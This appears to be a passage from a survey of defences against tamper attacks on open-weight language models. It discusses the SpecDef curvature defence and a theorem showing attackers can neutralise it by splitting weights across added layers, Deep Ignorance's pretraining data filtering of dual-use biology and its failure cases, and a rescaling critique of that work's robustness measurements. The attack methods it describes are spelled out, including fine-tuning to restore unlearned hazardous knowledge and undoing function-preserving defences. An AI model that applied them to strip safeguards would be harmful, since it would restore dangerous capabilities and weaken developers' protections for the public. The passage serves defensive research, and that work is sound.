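In the main experiment, Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to five randomly chosen layers of a Llama-3.1-8B model that had unlearned hazardous biology. They then tried to restore the knowledge at five learning rates, with three runs each. The table gives the average number of steps the attack needed to exceed 60 percent accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions. Where the attack did not exceed 60 percent, the table gives the accuracy after about 510 steps.

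| Defence | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 steps | 10 steps |
| RepNoise | 46.8 percent | 33 steps |
| RMU | 55.8 percent | 23 steps |
| NPO with SAM | 45.6 percent | 63 steps |
| TAR | 30.7 percent | 66 steps |
| SpecDef, $\alpha = 10{,}000$ | Diverged | Diverged |

"Diverged" means the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, at least doubled. Every run with SpecDef diverged within about ten steps, and accuracy on the hazardous questions stayed near 20 percent. The researchers count this as a success for the defender because the attacker ends up with a broken model. Before any attack, SpecDef changed scores on four tests of general ability by at most one point, even with a multiplier of one billion.

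SpecDef works only if its multiplier $\alpha$ is large enough. In harmful fine-tuning with BeaverTails, some runs succeeded against multipliers of up to 10,000, while every run diverged at one million. A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. With Muon, an optimizer that adapts to the geometry of the weights, relearning at the highest learning rate took an average of 316 steps without SpecDef and 140 with $\alpha = 1000$, although the second figure varied widely between runs. All the Muon runs diverged at 100,000.

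### The theorem that limits the method

These attackers fine-tuned the released weights without altering them first. Rosati and colleagues consider a more capable attacker, who has full access to the weights and may alter them before training. They exclude anyone with the resources to train a model from scratch or to copy the released model's abilities into another model. They acknowledge that the more capable attacker can undo SpecDef by combining the inserted layers with their neighbours, and they prove a limit that applies to a much wider class of methods, including ones that hide the change better.

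The first step of the argument is to show which parts of a network a defender can use. If the inputs are bounded and the activation functions do not amplify what they receive, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit while the outputs stay the same. Let $n$ be the number of layers and $M$ the largest singular value of any weight matrix. The theorem states that an attacker can reduce the largest singular value to

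$$M^{1/k}$$

by adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers. The attacker does this by spreading each large value over several layers. A value of one million, for example, becomes 100 in each of three layers.

The root puts the defender at a disadvantage, because squaring $M$ only doubles the number of layers the attacker needs to keep each value at the same level. The theorem is about singular values, and the evidence that restoring them also restores fast training comes from experiments. When the researchers applied SpecDef to one layer of the Llama model, one added layer was enough to restore training against a multiplier of 100,000, two against one million and three against one billion. In the last case, accuracy reached 61 percent after 30 steps.

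The attack requires more compute when more layers are protected. When SpecDef protected every layer of a small model with 360 million parameters, the attacker had to make the model about four times as large to overcome a multiplier of 100,000, and about ten times as large to overcome one of ten million. Enlarging the model raised the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Rosati and colleagues conclude that SpecDef may deter attackers with little skill or money and can prevent people from removing safeguards by accident, but that controlling the speed of training cannot give a security guarantee.

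The definition of a robust certificate leads to the same conclusion. The original model and the SpecDef model compute the same function, so they are two versions of one model. If the attack family includes converting the protected version back to the original, the protected version's shortest recovery time cannot exceed the original's. SpecDef can add only the work of making that conversion.

### Removing a subject from the pretraining data

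The main alternative to robust optimization is to keep a whole subject out of the pretraining data. The defender then has to define the subject but does not have to simulate an attacker. A function-preserving change to the weights cannot undo this defense, because the weights never contained the knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered dual-use biology out of a model's training data. This material has legitimate uses but could also help someone develop a biological weapon. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on such topics. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a trained classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage, and removed only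 4.96 percent of that stage's documents. Filtering took less than one percent of the computation used for training.

The researchers then trained each model on 550 billion tokens. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the removed subject but left their scores on unrelated tests about the same as the unfiltered model's. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens from the 24,453 documents. The filtered models resisted this better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, by more than a factor of ten according to O'Brien and colleagues. Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia text restored none of the hazardous knowledge. The same training quickly weakened *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text.

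O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps many. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run a few thousand more for little extra money. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. It is unknown how much data an attacker needs for real weapons knowledge, as opposed to these stand-in questions.

Because filtering does not depend on a particular attack dataset, an attacker should also gain little by rewording the same facts. But the experiments covered only biology, and the protection is limited to the filtered subject. A model trained without hazardous biology still has whatever it learned about malware or fraud.

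### Where filtering failed

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstracts. They point out that a person with access to such documents could read them without the model's help, which limits how much the model adds.

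The filtered models were also surprisingly vulnerable to attacks that altered their internal activations, at least on multiple-choice questions. The same attacks failed when the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The attacks may therefore have made the models better at guessing from the choices rather than restored their knowledge of biology.

Teaching the models false information did not help overall. The researchers rewrote the hazardous documents with errors and mixed these false versions into the final training stage. This slowed attacks slightly but often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. Even inaccurate texts may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

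Filtering training data seems poorly suited to preventing harms that do not depend on specialized facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another project, whose developers had filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that a model needs particular documents to learn precise scientific facts but can pick up a willingness to insult people or comply with harmful requests from many sources. If so, filtering cannot replace robust refusal for these harms.

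### The rescaling challenge to Deep Ignorance

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the claim that filtering slows attacks on a model. They rescaled the query and key matrices of the unfiltered model and the one with the strong filter. They then trained every parameter with plain gradient descent on 1,173 of WMDP's biosecurity questions, keeping 100 others for testing. Each attack used 293 updates, a single pass over the training questions. The three seeds differed only in the order of the questions. The table gives the average final accuracy in percent.

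| Model | Rescaling | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | None | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered | To speed up the attack | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered | To slow down the attack | 61.5 | 42.7 |

On the training questions, the rescaled filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. Rescaling alone also made the unfiltered model slower to attack than the filtered one, so a difference in recovery time between two released models does not necessarily reflect a difference in the knowledge they contain.

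Rosati and colleagues' experiment supports a narrower claim than the one they make at one point, that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured is simply an artifact of how the weights represent the model. On the held-out questions, which better measure general knowledge of the subject, rescaling closed a little more than half of the original 14.7-point gap, leaving the filtered model at 54.0 percent compared with 60.0. With 100 questions and three runs, the remaining six points could be due to chance, but the result does not show that the gap has disappeared.

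The comparison is also uneven because the researchers sped up the attack on the filtered model but tested the unfiltered one only as released and in a slower version. An attacker could also rescale the unfiltered model for speed, which might put it ahead again. A comparison that meets the standard of a robust certificate would need the fastest version of each model, with a learning rate tuned for each.

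The attack also differs from the original, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific documents for thousands of steps. This one used a few hundred steps on questions in the same format as the test. Rosati and colleagues did not repeat the longer attack with rescaled weights. But in the SpecDef experiments, they brought the filtered model above 60 percent without rescaling, in an average of about 126 steps at their highest learning rate. Apart from SpecDef, no defence added to a finished Llama model lasted as long at that rate, but the underlying models differ, so filtering may not be the reason.

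The challenge doesn't affect the main benefit of filtering, which is that the released model lacks much of the hazardous knowledge. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering may also slow attacks, but they object to treating the absence of information as a guarantee that it will. The newer *DETER* (2026), which presents a method for suppressing a subject during pretraining, measures resistance in a way that avoids part of the problem. It first tunes the attacker's learning rate, then measures how much fine-tuning on the subject the attacker needs to match a model trained without any filtering.
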